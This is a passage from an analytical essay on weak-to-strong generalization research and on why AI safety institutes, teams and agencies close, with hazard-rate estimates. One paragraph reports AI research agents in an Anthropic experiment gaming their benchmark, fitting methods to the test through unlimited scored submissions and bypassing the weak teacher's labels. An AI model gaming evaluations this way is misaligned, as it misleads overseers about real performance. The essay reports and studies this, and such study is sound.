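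The most serious failure occurs when the teacher has to label unfamiliar material. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a weak model on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs with 19 kinds of distortion. For 11 of the 19, the stronger student model trained on those labels did worse than its teacher. This resembles the situation that worried the Superalignment team, since people supervising a superhuman system would often have to judge work unlike any they had judged before.

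Jeon and colleagues' remedy uses several weak models as teachers for one student. The student starts with examples on which all the teachers agree, then learns how much weight to give each teacher. Jeon and colleagues report improvements of 55% in classifying images, 57% in classifying text and 33% in matching preferences over the best alternative. But choosing among teachers can't correct a mistake that all of them make, and human supervisors may well share blind spots.

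Other researchers have found related problems. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) examines misleading patterns that arise when some groups are rare in the training data, and proposes retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students with weak teachers still do worse than models trained on correct answers, and presents a method intended to learn which of the teacher's labels to trust.

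Theorists have meanwhile tried to explain when the effect occurs. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's error and concludes that the teacher must be accurate and well calibrated, so that when it is 80% confident, for example, it is right about 80% of the time. According to *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), training on one task can bring out the strong model's existing knowledge of that task while preserving its other knowledge. This supports the 2023 explanation, at least under the proof's assumptions.

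Some of the newest work changes the method more radically. *CritICL* (2026) helps a model by giving it critiques of the kinds of mistake that smaller models make. The model receives these critiques when it answers a question instead of during training. Performance fell when the researchers shuffled which critiques went with which mistakes, so the benefit did not come only from the extra text. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) extends the idea to a form of training in which the student learns from feedback on its own answers. Weak-to-strong generalization has clearly survived, judged by whether later work extends it.

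### The experiment that moved to Anthropic

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that combined the Superalignment team's method with its original goal of building an AI system that could do alignment research. Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, took part. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues assigned nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to raise the PGR. Each copy could propose methods, run experiments and share its findings with the others.

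Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a set of chat preferences. The Claude agents reached 0.97 in five more days, with about 800 hours of combined work and at a cost of about $18,000. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) adds that the best method also achieved a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse.

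The agents could submit unlimited sets of predictions and saw a score each time, so they had many chances to fit their methods to the test. Some also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and told the student to choose it and ignore the teacher. The researchers detected and disqualified such entries, but people supervising a system cleverer than themselves may not notice the cheating.

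Anthropic also tried one of the agents' methods on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4. The method estimates how often the teacher errs on different kinds of example and combines its labels with the strong model's own judgement. The gain was half a point, which could easily have been noise. According to Wen and colleagues, this method had scored 0.78, although Anthropic's summary describes it as the most effective one. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the method that scored 0.97 would have worked.

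Weak-to-strong generalization has not clearly been shown to work in practice. The 2023 paper described its methods as proofs of concept, not something to deploy, and the Sonnet trial gives no reason to revise that judgement. But the approach is part of the research programme at Anthropic, a major developer. Anthropic has since had Claude train models by itself to reduce deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards).

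### The rest of the agenda and the lines that stopped

OpenAI published two other relevant papers in June 2024, within weeks of dissolving the team. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, whose authors included Leike and Sutskever, is about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It separated GPT-4's internal activity into 16 million features that people could try to interpret. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, whose authors also included Leike, trained a model to point out errors in code for human reviewers. The papers match two parts of the team's plan, looking for trouble inside a model and using AI to help judge AI. But they were evidently near completion when the team ended, so they show only that OpenAI allowed researchers to publish work they had already done.

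Other parts of the plan have continued elsewhere. The team intended to search models automatically for bad behaviour, and researchers at Anthropic and other organizations now have automated auditing tools for that purpose. But OpenAI ended its commitment to pursue all the parts together in one team with a four-year deadline.

OpenAI released its weak-to-strong code with the 2023 paper, so outsiders could continue the research without the company's help. They had less control over the funding, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have held a second round of its $10 million grants programme.

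FHI's losses are harder to list because some of the research never began, including whatever the unspent part of the £13.3 million grant would have paid for. Other work was unfinished. Most of the results from Sandberg's programme on the physical limits of advanced civilizations were in a book that was still unpublished when FHI closed. FHI's researchers had also long been interested in digital minds, including whether an AI system could be conscious, but made the subject a larger focus only in the institute's last few years.

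Some lines of research at FHI ended for reasons other than its closure. FHI turned away from the ethics of human enhancement around 2010, when AI and existential risk seemed more urgent and the academic debate had settled into fixed positions. The reinsurance project with Amlin passed to another Oxford institute years before the freeze. Someone who compared FHI's subjects in 2008 with those that survive today would therefore blame the Faculty for decisions that FHI made itself.

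### Would others have had the same ideas?

*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about large language models, credits OpenAI with introducing weak-to-strong generalization. This doesn't establish how much later someone else would have introduced the approach if OpenAI had not.

Without OpenAI's "Weak-to-Strong Generalization", another group would probably have run a similar experiment before long. Researchers had studied learning from unreliable labels for years, and had also trained models on other models' answers. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra had proposed "sandwiching", a way of testing supervision that uses people of greater and lesser ability. EleutherAI's replication needed only small, openly available models, so other groups could have done similar work without OpenAI's resources. But they could not have used the GPT-4 family, and the results on those models gave the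 idea much of its early credibility.

The team's most durable contribution may be its measure, performance gap recovered. EleutherAI, Jeon and colleagues, and Wen and colleagues all report it, so readers can at least see whether a student beat its teacher and how far it fell short of the ceiling. Other researchers would presumably have devised something similar, but perhaps in several incompatible versions.

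FHI probably had more influence on timing, because it worked on its subjects when few others did. It launched its AI governance programme in 2017, five years before ChatGPT made the subject urgent for most governments. Without the programme, those governments would still have wanted advice, but fewer people would have been ready to give it. The unilateralist's curse was closer to existing work. It takes its name from the winner's curse, which economists had long studied in auctions. The highest bidder in an auction is often the one who has most overestimated the prize, and FHI applied similar reasoning to decisions that could harm everyone.

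Both institutions had also spread their main ideas before they ended. The Superalignment team published its paper and code five months before the dissolution, and FHI had 19 years of books, conferences and visitors. This makes it hard to separate the two explanations, since almost anyone who worked on these subjects later could have read the earlier work. The best evidence that others would have reached the same ideas anyway would be a matching discovery by people who had not seen the original. A successful institution makes such discoveries rare, because nearly all researchers in its field have heard of its ideas.

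## How universities, companies and governments end safety work

Researchers elsewhere could build on FHI's and OpenAI's published ideas without permission, but they could not take over FHI's posts or the Superalignment team's chips as freely, because the hosts controlled both. A host can usually end safety work without announcing a closure, by leaving posts empty, moving people to other work or keeping their results private. Which of these it does depends largely on whether it is a university, a company or a government.

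### Universities: posts, contracts and permission to raise money

A university's main powers over an institute are to refuse to create posts or extend contracts, and to forbid fundraising. Oxford used all of these on FHI.

Part of the conflict comes from how far ahead each side plans. Bostrom told Ough that Oxford's philosophers thought of hiring as finding someone to teach ancient philosophy and replacing that person 40 years later. This is a caricature by an aggrieved party, but a teaching department does need the same subjects covered for decades, whereas FHI wanted to work on whatever had become important. Donors also pay for research but leave the university with the risks of employing the researchers, including legal fees if somebody sues.

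That cost became very large at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which Stanford set up in 2019 to study the abuse of social media. Like FHI, it was a small, grant-funded group inside a large university, though it did not work on AI safety. It ran a project with the University of Washington that tracked false claims about the 2020 and 2022 American elections. Republicans accused the researchers of helping the government censor conservatives, which the researchers deny. Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* reports that conservative groups sued three times, that a House committee subpoenaed documents, and that Stanford spent millions of dollars defending its staff and students. If each of the team's eight members cost $200,000 a year, the whole team cost $1.6 million a year, less than even a $2 million legal bill.

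Alex Stamos, the founding director of the Stanford Internet Observatory, left in November 2023. By mid-June 2024 Stanford had let the research manager's contract expire, and Platformer's sources said that others had been advised to look for new jobs. In a public statement, the observatory denied that Stanford had dismantled it "as a result of outside pressure", but acknowledged that its founding grants would soon run out. Outside pressure could still have contributed, because political attacks can deter donors, and a research centre can then run out of money without anyone at the university deciding to close it. According to Michigan Public's *A major disinformation research team's future is uncertain after political attacks* (2024), the observatory had struggled to raise money in a hostile climate. Jackson (2024) recounts in *What the Fate of the Stanford Internet Observatory Means for Disinformation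 Research* that Jim Jordan, the Republican who led the House investigation, took credit for the news, though he had reason to claim a victory whether or not he had caused it.

Most of what remained was supported by a professor or a separate grant. Jeff Hancock, the faculty director, took over, and the observatory kept its work on child safety because it suited his research. The observatory's journal had its own grant from the Omidyar Network. The annual conference also continued, and its fifth edition is announced for October 2026 in Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center's *The Trust and Safety Research Conference*. The observatory stopped tracking election rumours as they spread.

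The University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public faced many of the same opponents and continued its research. House Republicans questioned its co-founder, Kate Starbird, for four hours, and Louisiana sued her. In June 2024 she told GeekWire that about 20 researchers were working on the subject and would cover that year's election. Walters reports in *The University of Washington is trying to weather a storm of setbacks* that by the autumn a team of 30 professors and students was working in shifts.

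One likely reason for the difference is that a professor already led the Washington center. Starbird's research on online rumours dated from 2013, six years before the center opened, and many of the people doing this work were faculty or students. Stanford's observatory relied more on staff whose jobs ended with their contracts. But this comparison covers only two cases, and Stanford may also have had larger legal bills.

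The Washington center survived, but its researchers, who had once downloaded 100 million Twitter posts a day, could afford only 10,000 by 2024. Hernandez (2025) reported in *What NSF funding cuts could mean for misinformation research at UW* that the National Science Foundation ended more than 400 grants in April 2025, many in the center's field.

### The Global Priorities Institute closes too

The Global Priorities Institute, which was in the same Oxford faculty as FHI, closed at the end of July 2025, less than 16 months after FHI did, according to its website, which gives no reason. Until then, its years of survival in that faculty had seemed to count against FHI's management.

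The institute had opened in January 2018 with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a promise of £2 million more from two private donors, according to EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute*. That page was last edited ten weeks before the closure and still describes a working research centre. One forum user was surprised that nobody had mentioned the closure (*barkbellowroar's quick takes*). The institute left its papers, its research agendas and a mailing list for any future project. Fourteen young economists from its training programme had gone on to universities including Stanford, MIT and Zurich. Some of its philosophers had worked directly on AI safety, for instance on how to design AI agents that do not resist being switched off.

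The Global Priorities Institute's closure weakens the idea that a well-behaved institute is safe at Oxford. It does not show that FHI's complaints about the Faculty were justified, because there is no public evidence that the Faculty closed the institute. The Faculty had also let the institute recruit while FHI could not, so the earlier comparison between the two is still some evidence about the hiring freeze.

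Universities also close interdisciplinary bodies unrelated to AI. University College London decided to close its Institute of Advanced Studies after about ten years, according to Times Higher Education's *UCL axes ‘utopian’ Institute of Advanced Studies*. The institute's 12 research clusters included ones on genocide and racism. Managers were still discussing how to support research across disciplines when the institute announced the closure. Research that belongs to no department has none to defend it when a university wants to save money or avoid trouble. But Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, an AI safety research group, both outlived the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), so having a university host isn't enough by itself to make a center close.

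### Companies: computing power, reporting lines and publication

OpenAI's managers could stop the Superalignment team's research without forbidding it, by refusing its requests for chips. Companies also decide whom a team reports to and which papers it may publish. In 2020 Google fired Timnit Gebru, a researcher on AI ethics, after she wrote a paper critical of large language models, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. Google said at the time that she had resigned. Several senior colleagues left after her.

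Microsoft's ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's AI principles, had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers at its peak in 2020. In October 2022 Microsoft cut the team to about seven and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. In a recording obtained by Platformer, John Montgomery, a vice-president, told the team that Microsoft's top executives were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he refused, but said the team was "evolving", not going away. On 6 March 2023 the remaining members learned on a call with him that Microsoft was eliminating the team.

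The team's pay was small compared with the revenue Microsoft hoped to gain. Microsoft had told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. At that rate, a week's delay in gaining one point would cost about $38 million, while seven employees at $400,000 each would cost $2.8 million a year. Not every delay loses customers, but managers who fear losing them have a strong reason to avoid advice that slows a launch.

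One of the team's last projects shows how little power it had. The researchers warned that Bing Image Creator could copy living artists' styles and suggested blocking the artists' names. Employees say Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without blocking the names. Microsoft says it modified the tool before launch in response to the team's concerns.

Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules. That office was also a central body, so being central does not fully explain why the ethics and society team was abolished. One difference is that the team was supposed to examine products one at a time, whereas a general rule rarely holds up a particular product. At OpenAI, too, a safety committee lasted longer than several teams.

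Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, moving most members to its generative AI group and some to AI infrastructure. A spokesperson said the company wanted them closer to its core products and that they would keep working on preventing harm, according to The Financial Express' *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team* (2023). Meta had laid off part of the team earlier that year, according to TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*.

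Safety research can last longer where it helps a company's reputation with customers. Anthropic, which presents itself as a safety-minded developer, was still publishing work by Leike's team almost two years after he joined. Ending that research would damage Anthropic more than losing the ethics and society team damaged Microsoft.

### When a funder collapses

The FTX Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's programme of grants for reducing long-term risks, did not host its grantees, so they kept their host institutions when it failed. Its staff resigned together on 10 November 2022, writing that there appeared to be "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor" (Fortune, 2022).

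Money already paid was not entirely safe either. Open Philanthropy invited applications from affected grantees, including those who had received their grants but wanted to set the money aside for FTX's creditors or depositors. It later recommended $753,162 to help individuals change careers, not counting its support for organizations.

FTX's collapse also hurt projects that had never taken its money. Open Philanthropy warned that it would have to choose among many more applicants and so fund a smaller percentage of them. If two funders each support 50 projects at £1 million apiece and one collapses, the other can still afford only 50 of the 100. If it judges all 100 on their merits and the two groups are equally good, about 25 of its original grantees will lose their funding.

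A funder can surprise its grantees without collapsing. Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants, later decided to stop funding some causes, and Open Philanthropy apologized to the affected grantees for the "negative surprise". Good Ventures also did not plan to fund research on whether digital minds could deserve moral concern, which Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore. The Global Priorities Institute worked on that subject, though its closing notice contains no mention of financial trouble.

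### Governments: appointments, mandate, budget and disclosure

A government can change an institute's purpose without dismissing anyone. It can rewrite the mandate, choose a new director, add tasks without changing the budget, or stop publication. The American administration did all of these between 2025 and 2026.

Ministers have other aims besides safety, such as attracting investment from the companies whose models the institute tests. Test results can also help one side in a dispute within the government. In July 2026 American officials were arguing over whether to restrict Chinese AI models, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. The Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese companies on a list that would stop Americans using their software without a licence. Officials who feared that such measures would stifle innovation had blocked them,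 but the release of Kimi K3 reopened the argument. Any report that CAISI published on a Chinese model could help one side of that argument against the other.

A political dispute outside an institute can be the first warning of trouble for it. The Pentagon effectively blacklisted Anthropic in February 2026, two months before the Commerce Department chose Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as CAISI's director. Anyone following that dispute could have foreseen objections to him.

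In December 2025 the international network of government institutes also changed its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with no mention of safety. The network depends on its members' staff and laboratories, so it lost little directly by changing its name. Seven months later, the British and American institutes published their joint test of Kimi K3.

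### Why Britain and America diverged

The British and American institutes were both part of government, and neither had a law of its own to protect it. Each was created by a leader who left office within 15 months, and each then dropped the word "safety" from its name and went through several directors. These similarities can't explain why one kept publishing its tests while the other largely stopped.

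Party politics explains part of the difference. Trump wanted to undo Biden's AI policy, whereas Labour had promised binding rules for the most powerful models and had little reason to discard a Conservative institute that tested them. This explains the change in the American mandate in 2025 better than it explains the halt to publication, because CAISI published evaluations of Chinese models under Trump in September 2025 and May 2026.

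Rivalry within the executive branch is a more convincing explanation for the halt, though unproven. CAISI had no backer strong enough to resist the NSA and the National Cyber Director, whereas in Britain the Home Office and the defence laboratory became the institute's partners.

Britain also needs its institute more than the United States needs its own. The American government can give orders to the leading developers, as it did when it restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. British ministers have no such power over American companies, so they rely on the institute's technical reputation and good relations with developers to see new models early. If they undermined the institute, they would lose access that they could not easily replace. Links with Anthropic therefore helped the British institute in the same year that Burns lost his job in Washington over such links.

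### Warning time

In this table, warning time is the time from the first clear sign of trouble to the closure or change. There is no public record of a warning for the Global Priorities Institute.

| Body | Host or funder | Trigger | Warning time | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | University | A long dispute, then unrenewed contracts | Over three years | Ideas, alumni and the governance team |
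| Global Priorities Institute | University | Not published | Unknown | Papers, research agendas and a mailing list |
| Stanford Internet Observatory | University | Political attacks and expiring grants | About seven months | A journal, a conference and work on child safety |
| Superalignment | Company | Both leaders resigned | About six months | Published methods and, at first, most of the staff |
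| Microsoft ethics and society | Company | Pressure to release products, then layoffs | About five months | The office that writes the rules, and transferred staff |
| Meta Responsible AI | Company | A move into product groups | Some months | Staff spread across other groups |
| FTX Future Fund | Funder | Collapse of its donor's company | About a week | Grantees who found other money |
| UK institute, renamed 2025 | Government | New government and new priorities | About seven months | Most of the work |
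| US institute, renamed 2025 | Government | Revocation of Biden's order | Over four months | Testing and company agreements |
| US institute, publication halt in 2026 | Government | A new testing process run by other agencies | About a month | Unpublished tests and reports on Chinese models |

These signs are easier to recognize afterwards. A sign is useful only if it appears less often at bodies that survive, and some obvious ones fail this test. Lawsuits and departing directors, for example, also occurred at bodies that survived. Opponents sued the Washington center as well as Stanford's observatory, and the British institute lost directors as the American one did.

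A better sign that a host will end safety work is that it refuses to replace people who leave. This happened at FHI and at Stanford before they closed, and Microsoft went further by moving most of its team elsewhere. At companies, an earlier sign is that managers turn down a team's requests or launch products against its advice. In government, the equivalent is losing control of announcements, as CAISI did a month before it had to stop publishing. Reassurances from the host are much weaker evidence. Montgomery told Microsoft's team that it was only evolving, five months before the team was eliminated.

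Early warning doesn't help an institute if its leaders wait to act. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" on FHI in 2019 or 2020, when the Faculty was adding rules and procedures. FHI would still have had its money, most of its staff and possibly a choice of new hosts. By 2023 its director was suspended and few staff remained to move together.

### Rival explanations

Some of these cases may be ordinary reorganizations. Meta reorganized its AI teams in 2023 and again in May 2025 to speed up development, according to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025). The second time, it split one large organization into smaller teams without cutting any jobs. A company that reorganizes this often will eventually break up a safety team, even if nobody there objects to safety work. But the Microsoft reorganization was more than routine, because an executive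 in the recording named commercial pressure as the reason for moving people. Even a reorganization that isn't meant to end safety work can do so if no one in the new structure has the time or authority to continue it.

Salib considered whether OpenAI had rationally closed a division it no longer needed, but rejected this because Sutskever and Leike could have switched to making AI more capable and so had no need to defend an obsolete team. He also considered that people at OpenAI might have come to disagree about the danger, but thought it irresponsible to disband the team so soon after the company had treated that danger as existential. In his view, either OpenAI had stopped taking safety seriously or the people who left were deluded. These two options leave out OpenAI's own explanation, that the research would work better inside other teams, which may be wrong but does not require anyone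 to be deluded.

It is also hard to tell whether a host institution ended safety work out of hostility or because it had lost the will to keep supporting it. Stamos and his research manager thanked Stanford for defending their work, including before the Supreme Court. A university trying to destroy the observatory would probably not have done that, but Stanford still let the contracts run out. Hostility is more plausible at Oxford, where former FHI staff described measures designed to throttle the institute, though they were all on one side of the dispute.

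Poor management explains much of FHI's closure but much less of what happened elsewhere. Members of Microsoft's ethics and society team said they generally tried to support product development, but they still lost their jobs. There are no public complaints about how the Global Priorities Institute treated its host university.

Dependence on a founder could explain what happened to the Superalignment team, which had little influence once Sutskever stopped coming to work, and to the observatory, which had no equivalent leader outside the faculty after its founder left. But the Global Priorities Institute closed after Eva Vivalt had succeeded its founding director, Hilary Greaves. The Washington center survived under one of its founders. Relying on a founder seems most dangerous when that person is also the institution's only link to the host's senior managers, as Sutskever was.

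Changing politics clearly mattered in Washington and at Stanford, but it can't explain why Microsoft and Meta broke up their teams, because they did so in the year when governments were setting up safety institutes. Several causes contributed to FHI's closure. At the pub gathering that staff called the institute's wake, Toby Ord described the closure as "overdetermined", meaning that more than one of the causes would have been enough on its own. If he was right, a better relationship with the Faculty or a new director might only have delayed it.

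## How long organizations and agencies usually last

By December 2026, two of the four main AI safety bodies had ended, and the other two had new names and mandates. Most American government agencies created since the Second World War have ended too. Whether AI safety institutions end unusually often depends on which institutions they are compared with and on what counts as an ending.

### How often government agencies end

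Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) examined the common opinion that government agencies "hardly ever die". It compared the agencies inside American executive departments in 1923 with those that existed in 1973. Only 27 of the 1923 agencies had disappeared, about 15%, or an average of roughly 0.3% a year.

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) showed that this method misses many endings. An agency created in 1933 and abolished in 1943 would be on neither of Kaufman's lists. Lewis instead used the government's official manual to find 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, of which 251 had ended by the end of 1997. Lewis gives the share as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, which is also the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

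That share can't be compared directly with Kaufman's, because the agencies had existed for different lengths of time. The hazard rate corrects for this by dividing the number of endings by the total number of years in which an ending could have happened. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress from 1972 until a new Republican majority abolished it in 1995, adds 23 agency-years and one ending. An agency created at the start of 1990 and still open in December 1997 adds eight agency-years and no ending. Lewis's agencies had 251 endings in 6,550 agency-years, or about 3.8% a year, more than ten times the rate in Kaufman's figures. At a steady 3.8% a year, an agency has a 68% chance of lasting ten years, and half of all agencies are gone after about 18 years.

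Lewis found that much of the risk was political. An agency's hazard rate was about 67% higher when the president was from a different party than the one in office when the agency was created. The rate was also about twice as high when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. In January 2025, all three higher-risk conditions applied to the US institute. On Lewis's estimates, the first two together would more than triple an agency's risk, yet the Trump administration rewrote the institute's mandate instead of abolishing it.

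British agencies seem less exposed to changes of government. Greasley and Hanretty, in *Credibility and agency termination under parliamentarism*, followed 723 arm's-length public bodies between 1985 and 2008. They found that a change of governing party did not affect the risk of termination, although right-wing governments and heavily indebted ones terminated more bodies. This is consistent with Labour's decision to keep the UK institute, which the Conservatives had founded. But the institute is part of a ministerial department, so their data would not have covered it.

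### The most dangerous age

Sociologists call the higher death rate of young organizations the "liability of newness". New organizations have few settled routines and few outside allies. Yang and Aldrich (2017) list several studies from the 1980s that support the idea, including Freeman, Carroll and Hannan (1983), which covered national labor unions, semiconductor manufacturers and newspaper publishers. Young organizations were at greater risk in all three groups, though the pattern depended on whether they dissolved or merged into another organization. Size also mattered, but age still had an effect after accounting for size.

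According to Yang and Aldrich, however, some later researchers found that failure rates rose during an organization's first months and fell only afterwards. A new organization can presumably survive for a while on its starting money and its founders' goodwill.

American agencies follow a slower version of the same pattern. In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) reanalysed 398 of Lewis's agencies, leaving out those meant to be temporary. They reasoned that politicians learn about an agency mainly from its rare public failures, and that abolishing it is difficult and almost impossible to reverse. Politicians therefore wait until they have seen enough failures to justify abolishing it. New agencies have had little time to fail, and those that survive to old age have usually shown that they seldom do. If this is right, the hazard rate should start low, rise to a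 peak and then fall.

The data broadly fit this pattern. In the simplest estimate, the risk peaks when an agency is about five years old, and in the fuller models it peaks between five and twelve. The British and American institutes both turned three in November 2026, so if they behave like these agencies, their riskiest years may still be ahead.

Carpenter and Lewis also found that American agencies were less likely to be closed when the federal deficit was large. Closing an agency costs money at first, for example in severance pay, and the government often has to pay somebody else to do the same work. Greasley and Hanretty's result on British debt suggests the opposite, so a budget crisis could make a safety institute either more or less likely to close.

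### Renaming, merger and other doubtful deaths

All these rates depend on the researchers' definition of an ending.

| Study | Bodies | Period | What counts as an ending | Share ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | Agencies in US executive departments | 1923–73 | Loss of the agency's separate boundaries | About 15% |
| Lewis | 426 US agencies | 1946–97 | Abolition, or a change of name, location and function together | 59% |
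| Carpenter and Lewis | 398 US agencies | 1946–97 | An official termination, with changes of name, functions, staff and organization | 57% |
| Greasley and Hanretty | 723 UK arm's-length bodies | 1985–2008 | Abolition, merger or renaming | 58% |

*Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations* (Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll, 2017) reviewed twelve such studies and ranked their definitions of termination from strictest to broadest. The definition affects how researchers count a merger of two agencies. One may count two deaths and a birth, another may count one death because the larger agency absorbed the smaller one, and a third may count no deaths because the merger was a reorganization.

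The annual rates in the review by Kuipers and colleagues are too low to use as hazard rates. The review gives Lewis's agencies a rate of 1.2%, less than a third of the 3.8% calculated above. Kuipers and colleagues divided the total share of agencies that ended by the 52 years of the study, but the average agency was in the data for only about 15 of those years. Their figures do still show that the studies vary widely.

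Agencies that count as ended can differ greatly in how much they lost. In 1995 the Bureau of Mines lost its staff and most of its functions. The National Biological Service stopped being a separate agency in the same period, but most of its people and work moved to the US Geological Survey. Carpenter and Lewis count an agency as alive if it legally exists, even if budget cuts have made it useless. They argue that such cases are rare and often lead to a legal ending anyway. By their rule, the order that stopped CAISI from publishing its test results would not count as an ending.

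Kuipers and colleagues want researchers to record each "transition" separately instead of classifying agencies only as surviving or not. Their encyclopedia entry *Organizational Demography* (2017) reserves "termination" for bodies that a government abolishes, merges or splits. Transitions also include replacement by a body with a new name or structure. Researchers who record every transition can later apply a narrow or a broad definition and see whether the answer changes.

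### A rough figure for the four main bodies

FHI lasted about 18.4 years and the Superalignment team about 0.9. By December 2026 the British and American institutes had each existed for about 3.1 years. Two endings in a combined 25.5 years is a hazard rate of about 8% a year, roughly double the rate for Lewis's agencies.

Because the 8% annual rate is based on only two endings, the true rate could be very different. The 95% interval runs from about 1% to 28%. If the true rate were 1%, bodies with this much history would produce two or more endings only about one time in 40. If it were 28%, they would produce two or fewer equally rarely. A new institution would have a 90% chance of lasting ten years at the lower rate and a 4% chance at the higher one.

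The interval easily includes Lewis's 3.8%. At that rate, 25.5 institution-years would produce one ending on average, and two or more about a quarter of the time. Even without its other problems, the figure would not show that AI safety bodies end unusually often.

The figure rises under broader definitions of an ending. The British and American institutes have not ended under Lewis's rule, because they stayed in the same departments when their names and tasks changed. If a new mandate makes a new body, both 2025 changes count as endings. A new name is enough under Greasley and Hanretty's rule, so the American institute's second renaming, in 2026, also counts. The total of 25.5 years stays the same because each successor is counted from the day its predecessor ends.

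| What counts as an ending | Endings | Rate per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure or dissolution | 2 | 8% | 1–28% |
| Also a change of mandate | 4 | 16% | 4–40% |
| Also a change of name alone | 5 | 20% | 6–46% |

So the choice of definition alone moves the estimate from 8% to 20%, without any disagreement about what happened.

### Why the figure can't be trusted

The intervals in the table account for chance but not for how the cases were chosen. Kaufman's method made agencies look more durable than they were, while a list of famous closures and renamings makes institutions look less durable than they are.

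Adding just two institutions could change the result substantially. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk dates from 2012, and the Centre for the Governance of AI has been independent since 2021. If both were still open in December 2026, they would add about 19 institution-years and no endings, and the rate would fall from 8% to about 4.5%. But picking two survivors by hand is no better than picking two failures, and adding the Global Priorities Institute would push the rate back up.

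The four also don't belong in one group, because an average of company teams and government agencies describes neither. A company can dissolve a team quickly and keep its staff, whereas closing a government agency may take an act of Congress. The combined rate also depends heavily on two cases. FHI accounts for nearly three-quarters of the years, while the Superalignment team existed for less than a year and accounts for half the endings. Without FHI the rate is 14%, and without Superalignment it is 4%.

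Lewis's agencies are a poor comparison. He excluded research institutions and offices too small for the official manual, so he would have left out FHI even if it had been a federal body, and possibly the US institute too. Three of the four bodies also began in 2023, and young bodies may fail more often than old ones even if nothing about AI safety makes them fragile. However, Kuipers and colleagues found that studies of public bodies disagree about whether new ones are at greater risk, although those that found an effect of old age agreed that it helps them survive.

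Glor (2013), in *Do innovative organisations survive longer than non-innovative organisations?*, pointed out that researchers know the death rates of particular populations of organizations but have not established a normal rate for organizations in general. A claim that institutions close "unusually often" therefore needs a specific comparison, such as other research teams at technology companies or other small institutes at universities.

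### The records that would settle it

A better estimate would start with a list of every AI safety body founded since a fixed date, say 1 January 2005. The compilers would have to decide which bodies qualify before looking up what happened to them. They could require at least three paid staff and a published statement that AI safety was a main purpose. They would also have to decide whether to date a team inside a company from its first day or from the day the company announced it.

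The names of AI safety organizations should come from documents written at the time, such as grant announcements, job advertisements and conference programmes. People asked for names today will mostly remember organizations that still exist or ended in public. Lewis makes the same point about old federal agencies, most of which people forget once they are gone. Company teams would be the hardest to find, since a developer can create and dissolve one without announcing it.

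For each body, the list would need:

- the founding date, the host and the legal basis, if there is one
- the funders in each year, and the share that came from the largest
- the number of staff in each year
- the date of every closure, merger, split, renaming, move and change of mandate
- where the staff, money and agreements went afterwards
- the last date on which someone confirmed that the body was still operating

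The last item lets researchers count the years a surviving body has lasted so far without guessing when it will end. They could use the yearly staff numbers to identify bodies that exist only on paper. They could also use the records of funders and hosts to check whether several endings had a single cause, such as the collapse of one donor, because ten closures after one bankruptcy are weaker evidence about the ordinary risk of closure than ten unrelated ones.

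Researchers could make the missing comparison by collecting the same information about similar bodies outside AI safety. For each university institute on the list, they could pick another of about the same size and founding year at a comparable university. They could match company teams and government units in the same way.

The field may be barely large enough to estimate how often its institutions end. Suppose the list held 100 bodies averaging six years each, or 600 institution-years. A true annual rate of 4% would produce about 24 endings and an interval of roughly 2.6% to 6%, while a rate of 8% would produce about 48 endings and an interval of 5.9% to 10.6%. Researchers could therefore just distinguish a rate like that of Lewis's agencies from one twice as high, but only by pooling all AI safety bodies. Estimating separate rates for universities, companies and governments would require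 either a much longer list or many more years of data.

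## Designing an institution to survive the loss of its host, funder or patron

No one yet knows how often AI safety institutions end, but founders can limit the damage from losing a host, funder or patron. FHI lost its host's cooperation while it still had plenty of money. The FTX Future Fund's grantees lost their funder but kept their hosts. The American institute lost its patron when the president who created it left office, but it kept its host and budget. Each kind of loss needs its own protection, because more money would not have solved FHI's problem and a more cooperative university would not have helped the FTX grantees.

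### Leaving a host

A research institute at a university is usually not a separate legal entity. The university employs the staff, signs the contracts and holds the grants, and it may also own the institute's data, name and web address. If their relationship breaks down, the staff can leave, but the university keeps most of the rest. An institute that registers as a charity can own these things and choose its own staff, but it has to pay for its own payroll, accounts, insurance and legal advice, which is expensive for a group of ten.

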